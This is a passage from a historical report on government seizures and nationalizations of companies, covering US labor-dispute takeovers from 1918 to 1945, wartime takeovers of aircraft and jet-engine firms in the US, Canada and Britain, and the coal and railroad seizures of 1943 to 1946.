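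They estimated that licensing raised American invention by 20 percent. Where Americans would otherwise have patented ten inventions, they patented about twelve.

One weakness of the comparison is that American firms chose which patents to license and may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. A later study of the German inventors addressed this by measuring each field's exposure as the number of US patents Germans had owned there, whether or not anyone licensed them. By this measure, German patenting rose by 30 percent in the exposed fields, the Hoover Institution reports. German firms whose patents the United States had licensed began to patent more in those fields, and more firms took up research there. The study suggests that new competition spurred them on.

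These results weaken the general claim that compulsory licensing must discourage invention. They do not refute Katznelson and Howells on aircraft, where the government forced down the royalties of domestic inventors who depended on it for sales. Patent counts also do not measure how well the new licensees could manufacture. An American firm licensed to make a German dye still had to learn how, but it had years of peacetime to do so, while the aircraft makers had about 16 months between the founding of the pool and the armistice.

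## How the US Army and Navy took over plants in labor disputes, 1918–1945

The US government seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in September 1918 because the company had rejected a ruling about unions. In the Second World War, labor disputes became the most common reason for a seizure. Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman ordered about fifty such seizures between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in August 1945, usually putting the Army or the Navy in charge.

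### Smith & Wesson rejects a ruling

The War Labor Board of 1918 had no power to enforce its decisions. In August it ruled on a dispute at Smith & Wesson's factory in Springfield, Massachusetts. According to a newspaper report, *Workers Allowed to Form Unions*, the ruling gave workers the right to organize and bargain through representatives they chose, and required the company to reinstate, with back pay, anyone it had fired in violation of that right.

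The company refused and, according to *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*, told the secretary of war that it had been unusually free of labor trouble and saw no reason to replace its own methods with the board's "fantastic" one. The War Department ordered the seizure on August 31, 1918, and took over the factory on September 13. A government corporation, the National Operating Company, ran it until January 31, 1919, and stopped the discrimination against union members.

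The seizure seems to have made little difference to production. A contributor to a gun collectors' forum looked at Army delivery reports and found no significant change in the supply of revolvers (*S&W 1917 vs. Colt 1917*). This evidence is weak, but it fits the seizure's purpose of making an employer obey.

President Wilson treated disobedient workers differently from Smith & Wesson, which lost control of its factory for four and a half months. Machinists in Bridgeport, Connecticut, had gone on strike against another of the board's awards. In his letter to them, *Woodrow Wilson to the District Lodge No. 55*, he pointed out that more than 90 percent of the workers affected had accepted the award, and he cited Smith & Wesson to show that he was being firm with employers too. If the machinists stayed out, they would lose access to war work for a year and could no longer claim draft exemptions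 based on their jobs, so they risked being sent to fight.

### North American Aviation and Air Associates, 1941

In September 1940, Congress gave the president a new seizure power in section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, which introduced a peacetime draft. Like the 1916 law on Army orders, section 9 let the president seize a plant in return for "fair and just" compensation if its owner refused a priority order, but it did not mention strikes.

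This was a problem in June 1941, when a strike stopped work at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California. The company was willing to fill its orders but could not. Roosevelt seized the plant anyway on June 9, without citing any statute. In *Executive Order 8773* (1941), he invoked the national emergency he had proclaimed two weeks earlier and cited the company's government contracts and the government's ownership of machinery, materials and unfinished work in the plant.

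That morning about 2,000 pickets had prevented 1,000 men from going back to work. *Strike Broken* reports that police used tear gas and the pickets threw the gas bombs back. The local Army commander advised using troops, who arrived in a convoy of 50 trucks. He soon telegraphed Washington, "Strike broken wide open. Employees streaming in." *Army Takes Over Plant* also quotes Attorney General Robert Jackson, who thought the situation was closer to an insurrection than a strike. Eleven years later, as a Supreme Court justice, Jackson voted against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

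The Army stayed after the strike was over. Jack Wilson, writing for a Trotskyist newspaper, counted more than 3,000 soldiers at the plant almost a week later and reported that the colonel in command controlled hiring and firing (*Army Keeps Its Bayonets Poised at North American*, 1941). He saw this as an attempt to crush the union. But although the strike had failed, the strikers got much of what they wanted. The Army returned the plant on July 2, after the company had agreed to a wage increase and to "maintenance of membership", which required union members to remain members to keep their jobs. Federal mediators had recommended both.

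Four months later the government used troops against an employer. Air Associates, a maker of aircraft parts in Bendix, New Jersey, had repeatedly challenged a close union election and refused to cooperate with federal mediators. *Executive Order 8928* (Roosevelt, 1941) explicitly allowed the Army to use troops. Time reported that 2,100 soldiers arrived with machine guns and fixed bayonets. The company's prime contracts with the Army were worth only about $1.4 million.

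Production soon returned to normal, but the labor dispute took longer to settle. The War Department pressed the directors to replace the managers and supported the company's weak finances with advance payments on its contracts. It stayed out of the wage talks, partly so that both sides would see it as impartial and partly because it thought the people bound by a contract should write it. The company and the union signed a contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later. Deliveries fell behind again within three months and improved only after the old managers regained control in April 1942.

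### The takeover of S. A. Woods, day by day

After Pearl Harbor, union leaders and employers promised to avoid strikes and lockouts, and a new National War Labor Board settled their disputes. Like the board of 1918, it could not enforce its orders. If a company or union refused to comply, the board referred the case to the president, who could order a seizure.

The S. A. Woods Machine Company of Boston made artillery shells in one plant and woodworking machinery in another. In the spring of 1942 it agreed to a wage increase but rejected three of the union's demands: maintenance of membership, arbitration of disputes under the contract, and a procedure for changing production rates. On August 1 the board ordered the company to accept all three.

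HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston* lists the newspaper coverage of what followed. On August 15 the company's president, Harry Dodge, argued that defying the board defended democracy. Two days later the company sought a court test. The board referred the case to Roosevelt on August 18, and he signed the seizure order the next day. That evening's paper did not expect the Army to act immediately, but a young major took over the plant that night and soldiers cordoned it off. By the following evening the Army was auditing the company.

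The officers then had to find someone to run the business. Roosevelt normally ordered the armed services to use the existing managers. When he ordered the seizure of a group of machine shops in Toledo in 1944, for example, he let the secretary of war act through anyone he chose, but told him to leave the managers in place as far as possible. In most seizures the managers agreed, and ran the plant as the Army's agents.

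At Woods the managers refused. The Army could not get the shareholders to replace them, as it had done at Air Associates, because the president and vice president held a controlling interest. In late September it brought in the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, to run the plant. The Army never again hired an outside company to run a plant it had seized in a labor dispute.

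Using another company also avoided legal problems. Army officials doubted that they could require people on a federal payroll to remain in a union, or that they could spend federal money on the back pay Woods had promised. Murray signed a contract with the union that included the board's terms and the raise.

In other seizures the officers wrote down the terms of employment in force when they arrived, so that neither side could later misrepresent them. This was often difficult because the board wrote its orders in general language and left employers and unions to work out the details. Managers sometimes saw a strike-related seizure as a chance to punish strike leaders, so for the first few days the Army might require its approval for any serious discipline. Unions brought the Army old grievances and asked it to remove supervisors they disliked.

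The Army also had a procedure for leaving a plant. It tried to resolve pending grievances, hand over any union dues it had collected, and get the company and union to sign a contract. An officer would then meet the union's leaders and urge them to keep the peace. If government money was paying for operations, the handover was supposed to happen at the end of a shift.

The Army's seizure of Cleveland Graphite Bronze on September 5, 1944, after a strike, was more routine. The plant reopened the next day under a lieutenant colonel, and the Army left two months later when it judged that the company and the union could cooperate again. The union claimed victory, but Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure* concludes that the takeover neutralized the grievance behind the strike. Federal conciliators eventually decided that grievance in the company's favor.

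The Army kept the Woods plants for three years, until August 1945. Nobody was on strike when it took them over, and the shell plant was in full production, but the union would probably have walked out if the government had let the company ignore the board. Before the war ended, the Army no longer needed shells from Woods and could buy them elsewhere for less. It kept ordering them because the country was short of woodworking machinery, which Murray was reluctant to make without the more profitable shell contracts. Labor officials in the War Department also feared that closing the plants would damage the government's labor policy.

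### The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943

In June 1943, during a series of national coal strikes, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, or Smith–Connally Act, over Roosevelt's veto. The act gave the government explicit authority to seize struck plants. Some of Roosevelt's opponents thought it gave him too much power, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*.

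The act extended section 9 to any plant, mine or facility that could produce something useful for the war. It froze the terms of employment at a seized plant unless the War Labor Board approved a change, and it allowed the government to prosecute people who encouraged strikes there. The act gave the government 60 days to return a plant, counted from when the plant was working efficiently again rather than from the seizure. Nearly two-thirds of the labor seizures after the act took effect lasted more than 60 days in all.

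The seizures also moved further from war production. In November 1943 the Army took over leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, where some skilled workers had left the main union and formed their own. The tanneries processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. When they reopened after Thanksgiving weekend, 82 percent of the workers reported for work. In February 1944 the Army seized seven textile mills in Fall River that made luxury goods for civilians. Other mills in the city made netting and insect cloth for the armed forces, but the Army did not take those.

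The War Department had tried to stay out of both disputes. John Ohly, an Army labor official who wrote the service's history of its seizures, *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (2000), explained the real purpose of the Salem takeover in a memo that December. He wrote that the Army talked publicly about maintaining production, but "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". In his account, the government wanted to uphold its rule against wartime strikes and make people obey the board.

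### The Philadelphia transit strike

On August 1, 1944, white employees of the Philadelphia Transportation Company struck to keep Black workers from being promoted to streetcar operator. The War Labor Board had ruled against segregation at the company. Roosevelt seized the transit system on August 3, relying partly on the 1916 transportation law that Wilson had used to take over the railroads.

Unlike most strikes, this one continued after the government took over. In a wage dispute, the Army could have encouraged a compromise, but here it had to either enforce the board's ruling or abandon it. The strike ended on August 7, and the government brought strike leaders to court. The short seizure achieved its aim, and the Army returned the system on August 17 without changing anyone's terms of employment.

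Strikes over race also led to seizures outside Philadelphia. In December 1943 the Army seized Western Electric's plant in Baltimore after a strike against another of the board's rulings on segregation, and held it for three months. In July 1945 a strike over racial discrimination led to the seizure of a Texas Company refinery in Port Arthur.

### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward sold clothing and household goods by mail and through stores across the country. Its head, Sewell Avery, disliked unions and the War Labor Board. In 1942 he refused to accept the board's terms for the company's Chicago warehouse unless the president personally ordered him to. Roosevelt gave the order, and Avery complied under protest, according to Lawfare. When the union contract expired, Avery refused to renew it and said the union no longer represented most of the workers. The workers went on strike in April 1944.

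Montgomery Ward had a serious legal argument. The War Labor Disputes Act gave the board jurisdiction only over disputes that might "lead to substantial interference with the war effort", and the company said it did no war production and had no government contracts. The government feared the strike would spread to other industries in Chicago, where truck drivers and railroad workers were already refusing to handle the company's goods.

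Roosevelt ordered the secretary of commerce to seize the Chicago properties on April 25. He did not cite a specific statute. Attorney General Francis Biddle defended the seizure by citing Smith & Wesson. When Avery refused to leave his office, soldiers carried him out of the building. The Commerce Department held the properties for two weeks, long enough for the workers to vote to keep the union, and then withdrew. Avery still refused to extend the contract.

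By December the company was also rejecting the board's decisions on ten of its stores. Four were in the Detroit area, which Roosevelt called the heart of war production. He wanted to seize the company's properties again, and he chose the Army because the Commerce Department had handled the earlier seizure badly. The War Department protested that running a mail-order business would damage its reputation and divert troops from combat. It nevertheless took over properties in Detroit and elsewhere on December 28, this time under both section 9 and the 1943 act.

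The managers would not cooperate. The Army impounded the company's records and fired store managers and senior supervisors. It also had to seize several properties without labor disputes, because the properties with disputes could not operate without them. Even small decisions became complicated, and the Army consulted three federal agencies before giving the unions the information they requested about individual wages.

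A federal district court ruled the seizure illegal but let the Army stay while the government appealed. The War Department put off most of the union's main demands for fear of hurting its case, and the workers became bitter about the delay. An appeals court upheld the seizure in June 1945. The Army then enforced most of the board's terms, although disagreements over the company's revenues slowed it down. It left in October, two months after the war had ended, after a seizure of almost ten months. Avery lost in the appeals court, but his determined resistance had made it a lot of work for the Army to run the business without him.

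### Fifty seizures

Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a table of seizures to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel decision. It has 50 entries for labor disputes between June 1941 and Japan's surrender. Another eight seizures had other causes, such as poor management at the aircraft maker Brewster. The table contains a few misprints and sometimes combines several companies in one entry, but it gives a good idea of the general pattern.

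| Labor seizures, June 1941 to August 1945 | Entries |
|---|---|
| All | 50 |
| Lasted 30 days or less | 13 |
| No work stoppage recorded | 10 |
| Strike continued or resumed under government control | 8 |
| Maintenance of membership introduced | 15 |
| No change in terms of employment | 16 |

The shortest seizures, of some machine shops in Toledo and a Cleveland electric company, lasted two days. The government held a small Illinois railroad, the Toledo, Peoria & Western, for three and a half years.

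Seizures usually ended strikes. In about thirty of the forty entries that record a stoppage, work had resumed by the day after the seizure and the strike did not restart while the government was in control. Three of the eight failures involved coal miners, who were better organized than most workers and could strike across a whole industry.

Strikers had several reasons to go back. The government was now responsible for enforcing the board's decision, so a union that expected to win had little reason to stay out. Strikers also risked prosecution and could lose their draft deferments. When the Navy seized machine shops in San Francisco over a union's resistance to overtime, the government canceled deferments and gasoline rations. Some strikes would probably have ended soon anyway. The dates in the table do not measure later output, and the Air Associates plant fell behind even after work resumed.

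### Whom did the seizures favor?

The government used seizures against strikers at Inglewood and Salem and against managers at Woods and Montgomery Ward. In most of the ten seizures with no recorded stoppage, it forced employers to obey. One of the ten, Montgomery Ward's Chicago properties, is wrongly included, because the workers there had gone on strike. Another involved a threatened national railroad strike. In each of the other eight, the government introduced something the War Labor Board had recommended, usually maintenance of membership.

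FEE, a free-market organization, argues that unions learned to exploit government seizures, and that the 1941 strikes at North American Aviation and at Federal Shipbuilding in New Jersey gave Roosevelt a pretext to seize the plants and run them as the unions wanted. Federal Shipbuilding fits this account fairly well, since workers struck after federal mediators recommended maintenance of membership, and the rule took effect once the government was in control. North American fits less well, because troops there cleared the way for workers who wanted to cross the picket line.

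The unions' gains also did not always outlast the seizures. At nine of the fifteen plants where the government or the parties introduced maintenance of membership, the owners did not have to keep the rule after they regained control. These nine included Federal Shipbuilding and the Montgomery Ward stores that the Army took in December 1944. Wage increases, which came with at least a dozen seizures, lasted more often.

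Employers still had reasons to resent the seizures. The board could not enforce its own orders, yet a company that rejected one could lose control of its business, even if its workers were on the job and it was supplying everything the military had ordered. Under the original section 9, an owner could avoid seizure by supplying the government. By 1944 that was no longer enough, and even a company far removed from war work could lose its stores. Owners who wanted a court ruling might wait until the war was nearly over for one, as Avery did.

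Unions disliked seizures too, because striking against the government was much riskier than striking against an employer. Frankfurter later wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that by 1947 both industry and labor were "fiercely hostile" to seizures. The government's wartime power to seize struck plants had expired at the end of 1946, and Congress did not renew it.

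## Aircraft and jet-engine firms taken over for poor performance, 1942–1946

Between 1942 and 1944, the American, Canadian and British governments took over four aircraft or engine companies that they considered badly run or too important to leave alone, and they had to find new people to run them. The US Army usually left managers in place when it seized a plant over a strike, but a government could not do that when the managers were the reason for the takeover. Only the takeover of Brewster Aeronautical, in the United States, was a seizure in the strict sense. Canada and Britain nationalized the other three companies.

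### Brewster Aeronautical

Brewster was a carriage maker's aircraft division until 1932, when the engineer James Work bought it for $30,000. By 1940 it was selling a fighter, the Buffalo, to the US Navy and several foreign governments. It had also taken large orders for a dive bomber, the Buccaneer, which first flew in June 1941 and proved overweight and hard to maneuver. Brewster had accepted more work than its plants could handle, and deliveries ran late.

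President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Navy to seize Brewster Aeronautical's plants on April 18, 1942. The Navy chose George Westervelt, an officer who had once managed its own aircraft factory, to run them. It kept control for only a month, while the company got new directors and a new president. Production problems and disputes with the union continued, and in 1943 the shipbuilder Henry J. Kaiser took over management.

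Brewster built about 500 Buffalos in the four years before the seizure. In the two years after it, the company built 735 Corsairs, a fighter designed by another company, and most of its 771 Buccaneer bombers. This increase is less impressive given that American aircraft production as a whole grew about fivefold between 1941 and 1944. The new managers raised output, but they could not make the Buccaneer a useful bomber, and none ever saw combat.

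In 1944 the Navy canceled Brewster's Corsair contract because other companies could supply all the fighters it needed. Some workers protested by refusing to leave the plants. Brewster had no other large customer and went out of business in 1946. The Navy kept the company's Pennsylvania plant as a research center until 1996.

### Victory Aircraft

National Steel Car, a Canadian maker of railroad cars, began building aircraft in 1938 at Malton, near Toronto. Canada later chose the plant to make the Lancaster, a British four-engine bomber much larger than anything the company had built. Production problems made the government doubt the company's managers, and in November 1942 it took the plant and gave it to Victory Aircraft, a new state-owned company whose president was the mining executive J. P. Bickell. National Steel Car kept its railroad business.

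Victory finished its first Lancaster in August 1943 and built 430 by the end of the war. Nobody can know how many National Steel Car would have built, but the change of owner did not stop the plant from producing a difficult aircraft within nine months. British factories were already mass-producing the Lancaster, so Victory did not have to solve the kind of design problems that Brewster had failed to solve.

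The government did not plan to stay in the business, and in 1945 it sold Victory to the Hawker Siddeley Group, the British owner of the company that had designed the Lancaster. The plant became the base of a new company, Avro Canada, which employed about 50,000 people by 1958.

### Britain's powers over companies

British ministers had a range of powers, which Ashworth (1953), in *Contracts and Finance*, an official history of war purchasing, sets out:

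- Under the Ministry of Supply Act 1939, the minister could order a company to put government work first, or to accept a government contract on terms he thought fair. If it disobeyed without a reasonable excuse, he could authorize someone else to run all or part of the business.
- Defence Regulation 55 let ministers control what companies produced, what they charged and how they carried on essential work. A related regulation let inspectors enter a company and examine how it did the work.
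- Defence Regulation 78 let a minister, with the Treasury's consent, transfer all the shares in a company to people he had chosen.

The 1939 act let the minister replace a company's managers without buying the company, but only after it had disobeyed him. A badly run company might be doing its best to follow his orders, and in that case he could not use the act.

Ministers used Regulation 78 only when they thought nothing else would get the necessary production. The Ministry of Supply used it nine times. The new directors had as much freedom in daily business as those of an independent company, though the ministry could set general policy.

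The Treasury set the price at fair market value. Shareholders could appeal to arbitrators, who could raise the price but not lower it. Prices varied widely, according to a list in Hansard (1952). The government paid £55,750 for the instrument maker S. G. Brown, whose shares had a face value of £30,000. It paid sixpence for each £1 share of a small coal company that already owed the government £31,700.

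### Short Brothers

Short Brothers had built aircraft since 1908. During the war it mainly built the Sunderland flying boat and the four-engine Stirling bomber. Sir Stafford Cripps, a socialist lawyer, became Minister of Aircraft Production in November 1942 and soon started changing the management of companies that he thought could do better. In December he appointed a new managing director at Fairey Aviation, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, and the engine maker Napier also changed hands.

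Cripps asked Sir George Schuster, a member of Parliament, and the industrialist Robert Barlow to investigate Short Brothers. After reading their report, he decided to replace the directors (Hansard, 1943). He also took all the shares under Regulation 78, effective March 23, 1943. When an MP asked why he had not simply requisitioned the company and paid rent, Cripps answered that he could requisition only physical assets, and that nobody could take over those assets without taking over the business (Hansard, 1943).

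MPs from both sides wanted to know what would happen after the war. Regulation 78 did not provide for giving shares back, and one member accused Cripps of using a temporary production problem to nationalize the industry "by the back door". Cripps replied that he could act only within the rules Parliament had made, and that a later government could let the shareholders buy their shares back.

The Treasury set the price at 29 shillings and 3 pence per ordinary share, the middle of the market quotations on March 17, six days before the transfer (Hansard, 1943). The total, including preference shares, was £1,472,182.

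Some shareholders argued in court that because the state had bought the whole company, they should divide the value of the whole business, which could be worth more than the market price of all the shares. In *Short v Treasury Commissioners*, the Court of Appeal ruled that shareholders are not legally part owners of a company's business. Each had only shares to sell, and the price stayed at 29 shillings and 3 pence a share. The government therefore got complete control without paying extra for it. Ashworth still thought Regulation 78 was expensive for the government, because the price included goodwill (the value of a company's reputation and customers), from which the state gained nothing.

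A year after the takeover, Cripps reported that the company had delivered 69 percent more aircraft in the 12 months to March 31, 1944, than in the previous 12 months, with fewer workers on average. According to Hansard (1944), the MP who asked for the figure was Schuster, whose investigation had led to the takeover.

Other MPs were skeptical. One asked when Cripps had changed his mind, since he had earlier said that no valid comparison would be possible (Hansard, 1944). Cripps said only that he now had enough experience to judge. The company had planned changes in production before the new managers arrived. The figure also counted aircraft delivered, whatever their size or usefulness (Hansard, 1944). By November 1943 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had stopped sending Stirlings to bomb Germany, because they could not fly as high as the Lancaster and were suffering heavy losses.

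Better management probably still explains some of the increase, which was large and achieved with fewer workers. But the state took on more of the financial risk. According to Ashworth, the new directors refused to accept fixed prices, so the ministry paid them based on actual costs. Some workers also complained about the new management at a union meeting outside one of the factories in June 1943 (Hansard 1943).

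The war had justified taking the company, but the state still held the shares in 1952 and did not sell the business until 1989.

### Frank Whittle's research company

The government bought Power Jets, a research team, for its expertise. The team's founder, Frank Whittle, was an RAF officer who had patented a jet engine in 1930. His engine compressed air and burned fuel in it. The hot gas turned a turbine, a bladed wheel that drove the compressor, then left the engine at high speed, pushing the aircraft forward.

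Whittle started the company in January 1936 with two former RAF pilots and a firm of investment bankers. The state had a stake from the beginning. The Air Ministry held shares through a trust (Whittle 1945), and it had let Whittle dispose of his invention only on condition that the government could use it free of charge (Hansard 1944).

Power Jets never had much private money. *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline on a website about Whittle, says that the founders hoped to raise £50,000. The bankers put in £2,000 at first and said in March 1937 that they could not go beyond £5,000. The first engine ran a month later. An unfavorable report by a government scientist led the Air Ministry to start its own turbine research but not to support Power Jets. The company did not get its first government contract, worth £5,000, until March 1938. By then the work was becoming an official secret, which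 made it harder to attract investors.

In 1940 the Ministry of Aircraft Production agreed to pay all of Power Jets' expenses, backdated to July 1939, plus a fixed sum as profit. The ministry also received some of the company's shares. Power Jets had only 25 employees in January 1940, and after the agreement it depended on the state for almost everything.

The government did not want a company as small as Power Jets to manufacture engines. In April 1940 it ordered production engines from the car maker Rover and from British Thomson-Houston, an electrical company that had built Whittle's first engine, and limited Power Jets to research. One of Whittle's engines first powered an aircraft on May 15, 1941, in a 17-minute flight. That October the government flew another engine to General Electric in the United States, along with several Power Jets employees who could explain it. An American aircraft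 flew with General Electric's version a year later.

Rover worked on Whittle's designs for more than two years, but the arrangement went badly. *The Rolls-Royce Derwent Mk.1* (McCutcheon, 2025) reports that Rover made changes Whittle thought unsound and, with the ministry's support, secretly worked on its own redesign. Rover's trouble resembled that of the American factories in 1917 that had permission to build airplanes but little experience of building them. At the end of 1942 Rolls-Royce, which already knew how to develop and manufacture aircraft engines, took over Rover's jet contract and the factory. By May 1943 the engine had passed a 100-hour test.

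### A sale with one alternative

In April 1943 Whittle proposed nationalizing the whole jet-engine industry. He argued that his shareholders were the only private investors who had risked money on the jet engine, while the government was giving their patents and know-how to other companies with state contracts. Cripps told him in October that he would nationalize only Power Jets.

Cripps did not use Regulation 78. He told the directors of Power Jets that the government would soon take back the company's state-funded factory and make it the center of a national research establishment. He expected this to leave the company inactive until the end of the war. The other option was for the state to buy the company. Cripps said that the directors had "decided to adopt the alternative of purchase by the State" (Hansard, 1944), but if they had refused, they would have been left with a company that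 had no factory and no work.

According to the timeline, Cripps said in December that the Treasury would not pay more than £100,000. The ministry later raised its offer to £135,000 and refused arbitration. The directors reluctantly accepted in January 1944, and the two sides completed the terms on March 28. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, gives the price as £135,563 and 10 shillings. Short Brothers' shareholders had a right to arbitration because Cripps took their company by compulsion, but Power Jets' shareholders did not because theirs was officially a voluntary sale.

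An MP told Cripps that many small shareholders thought the terms unfair (Hansard, 1944). He mentioned one who was a prisoner of the Japanese and could not vote on the sale. He also asked whether the government would treat inventions owned by large companies in the same way. Cripps answered that this was "a specific case" and not a policy. The exchange suggests how much the state's bargaining power depended on the size of the company. Rolls-Royce also worked on jets under government contract, but it had other products and its own factories.

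Whittle had given his shares to the state and received none of the purchase money. The government paid him £10,000 in April 1944, and a commission on awards to inventors raised this to £100,000 in 1948. In 1951 the US government paid Britain about £1.4 million for 20 years' use of about 200 of the company's patents, more than ten times what Britain had paid for the whole company.

### Why the engineers left

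The government combined Power Jets with its own turbine researchers, according to The National Archives' *Records of the National Gas Turbine Establishment and predecessors*. Harold Roxbee Cox, who had run the official program for sharing jet technology, became chairman and managing director, and Whittle became chief technical adviser. The company's new name included "Research and Development". Cripps promised Parliament that private engine makers would get the results of its research (Hansard, 1944).

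These engine makers did not want a state-owned competitor, and according to Cranfield University's account of Roxbee Cox's career, Power Jets no longer had any competitive position in manufacturing. But its engineers kept designing and building engines for flight. In October 1945 Whittle flew a Meteor, Britain's first jet fighter in service, with two engines made by Power Jets. Important staff began to leave that month.

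Whittle resigned in January 1946. Evening Star's *Jet Propulsion* (1946) reported in February that he said he had no dispute with the company but disagreed with the policy the government had imposed on it. Sixteen of the company's leading engineers also resigned. The timeline dates their resignations to January, but newspapers and Parliament discussed them as news in April. Chronicle (Levin)'s *Jet Engine Experts Resign* (1946) reported that one of the engineers said they had left because the government had ordered them to stop making jet engines for flight and concentrate on experimental research. He thought several promising designs would now probably never appear.

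The responsible minister, John Wilmot, defended the policy, saying that the government could contribute most by concentrating on research and leaving manufacture to industry (Hansard, 1946). In June 1946 the company became the National Gas Turbine Establishment, a government laboratory.

The engineers objected to losing the chance to build complete engines and see them fly. State ownership itself seems not to have driven them away, since they worked for the state for almost two years and Whittle had wanted it to own even more of the industry. But Britain's wartime limits on changing jobs may have kept some of them at the company until the war ended.

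### How much Britain lost

By 1944 other companies were already using most of what Power Jets had invented. Rolls-Royce had been developing Whittle's engine for more than a year, and the RAF began to receive Meteors powered by it that May. Grace's Guide reports that nearly every engine company was producing its own designs, which left Power Jets without a realistic income. The makers of pumps, burners and other parts had also improved on the original, according to Papers Past's *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*.

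Historians disagree about how important Whittle's team was by then. Russell, reviewing Hermione Giffard's book *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016), finds it convincing that manufacturers' production skills were central to making engines in useful numbers. A critic writing for IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, accuses Giffard's research of gross factual errors and objects in particular to the claim that government scientists did more than Whittle to shape the later jet engine. On either view, Britain could go on making jet engines without Power Jets. The manufacturers Rolls-Royce and de Havilland had built 745 by 1945.

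The aircraft industry lost most of the engineers' future work. A newspaper correspondent reported that only two of the sixteen who resigned would stay in the industry (Chronicle (Levin), *Jet Experts Want to See Their Engines Made*, 1946). Most of the others went to develop turbines for surface transport. Rolls-Royce had the drawings and years of experience with the engine but did not get these engineers. Nobody can say what their next engines would have been worth, though Britain had several other capable teams by 1946, which limited the damage. In 1940, when Power Jets had 70 employees and the only complete Whittle engine, sixteen resignations could have stopped the work.

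### Comparing the four takeovers

| | Brewster | Victory | Short Brothers | Power Jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Late deliveries and poor management | Doubts about managers before a large new order | Poor management, after an inquiry | State wanted a national research center |
| New management | Naval officer, then outside executives | State-owned company under a mining executive | Directors chosen by the minister | Government scientist, with Whittle as adviser |
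| Staff | Workers stayed, but labor disputes continued | Workers stayed with the plant | Slightly fewer workers | Whittle and 16 leading engineers resigned in 1946 |
| Output afterward | More aircraft, about half of them unfit for combat | 430 Lancasters | 69 percent more aircraft in a year | Research and experimental engines |
| Exit | Returned after a month; closed after losing its last contract | Sold in 1945 | State-owned until 1989 | Became a government laboratory |

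The governments wanted the three aircraft factories to build more planes from existing designs, and a new manager could help by organizing the work better. Results depended heavily on the design, which is why Victory did so much better with the Lancaster than Brewster did with the Buccaneer. Power Jets produced new knowledge, and the people who produced it could leave, as AI researchers could today. But this contrast rests on one research company, which lost its engineers after its work changed and at the end of a war.

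The output figures also come from companies that governments chose for their poor performance. Production at such companies often recovers whoever is in charge, as late designs get finished and new workers learn their jobs. A fairer test of state ownership would compare Short Brothers with Fairey, where Cripps changed the managing director but did not buy out the shareholders. If Fairey improved as much, then new management caused the improvement and the government did not need to buy Short Brothers' shares. Cripps drew no general lesson from the 69 percent, and he said no when an MP asked whether he would now take over the rest of the aircraft industry.

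## Coal mines and railroads under government flags, 1943–1947

When the US government seized the coal mines and railroads because of strikes, it left nearly everyone in place, whereas governments that took over badly run aircraft companies had to find new managers. No agency had enough people to supervise thousands of mines as closely as the Army could supervise a single plant. On an ordinary working day, a seized mine looked much as it had before, apart from a flag and some notices.

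### Flags over the coal mines

On May 1, 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Interior Secretary Harold Ickes to take possession of the coal mines where miners were striking or threatening to. Ickes seized most of the country's mines the same day. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government made mine officials agree to act as its agents, required every mine to fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!", and appealed to miners to dig coal as a public duty.

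The United Mine Workers kept striking anyway. In June, Ickes announced that the government, as operator of the mines, would fine 530,000 miners a dollar for each of the five days they had just missed, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *New Agreement* (1943). He planned to deduct the fines, $2.65 million in total, from their pay and give the money to charity.

The dispute lasted a year and included four general strikes, according to Papers Past's *Coal Wage Agreement*. In May 1944 the War Labor Board approved a contract between the union and the owners of most of the soft-coal mines. It paid $8.50 a day, including pay for time spent traveling underground to the coal. The contract followed the pattern of one the government had made with the hard-coal miners, so the owners were adopting terms that officials had negotiated.

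### The railroads, 1943–1946

Roosevelt seized the railroads on December 27, 1943, three days before a planned strike. *Executive Order 9412* (Roosevelt, 1943) relied on the 1916 law that President Woodrow Wilson had used to take the railroads. But Roosevelt told the secretary of war to leave the companies' managers in charge as far as possible, whereas William McAdoo had run the lines as a single government system in 1918. The companies kept collecting fares in their own names, honoring their contracts and, unless the secretary objected, paying dividends.

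TIME's *LABOR* (1944) described the Army's arrival at the Union Pacific's headquarters in Omaha. Two officers carried copies of the president's order to the executive floor and knocked on doors until they found a vice president. The company gave them desks and a map of its network. Seven railroad presidents became colonels and stayed in their jobs. The Army also sent a lieutenant to a four-mile railroad in Pennsylvania that had two employees, but decided four days later that he wasn't needed.

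The Army's control of the railroads ended on January 18, 1944, after three weeks. The seizure prevented the strike but angered the unions, including fifteen that had already agreed not to walk out. They had spent decades building a system of mediation, and Roosevelt had intervened the day before they were due to argue their case. TIME argued any union big enough to be heard at the White House no longer needed to fear an unfavorable ruling from a lower board.

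President Harry Truman seized the railroads again on May 17, 1946. Two of the twenty railroad unions had rejected an emergency board's findings and called a strike for the next day, he explained in a statement (Truman Library, 1946). His order still relied on wartime laws, although the fighting had ended nine months earlier (Truman Library, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*).

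The seizure delayed the strike by only five days. The two unions then walked out, even though the government now controlled the railroads. On May 25 Truman asked Congress for the power to draft people into the armed forces if they struck against the government. During the speech an aide handed him a note saying that the unions had settled. The House passed his bill that evening, but the Senate removed the draft provision.

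### The government signs a contract

Four hundred thousand soft-coal miners had been on strike since April 1, 1946, according to *1946 Coal Strikes*, a National History Day student research project. Their leader, John L. Lewis, wanted mine owners to pay 7 percent of their payrolls, about $70 million a year, into a union-run health and welfare fund. The fund would pay for doctors, hospitals, life insurance and the retraining of disabled miners. He also wanted committees of union members with the power to pull miners out of dangerous areas.

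*The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck, 1947) reprints the owners' reply. The owners rejected the fund, arguing that social welfare was a matter for legislatures and that the union was claiming a power to tax. They had offered to discuss a smaller fund for victims of mine accidents, perhaps run by the Red Cross. They said the safety committees would let the union close any mine at will, since coal mining is always dangerous. When Truman proposed binding arbitration, they accepted it only for wages and hours.

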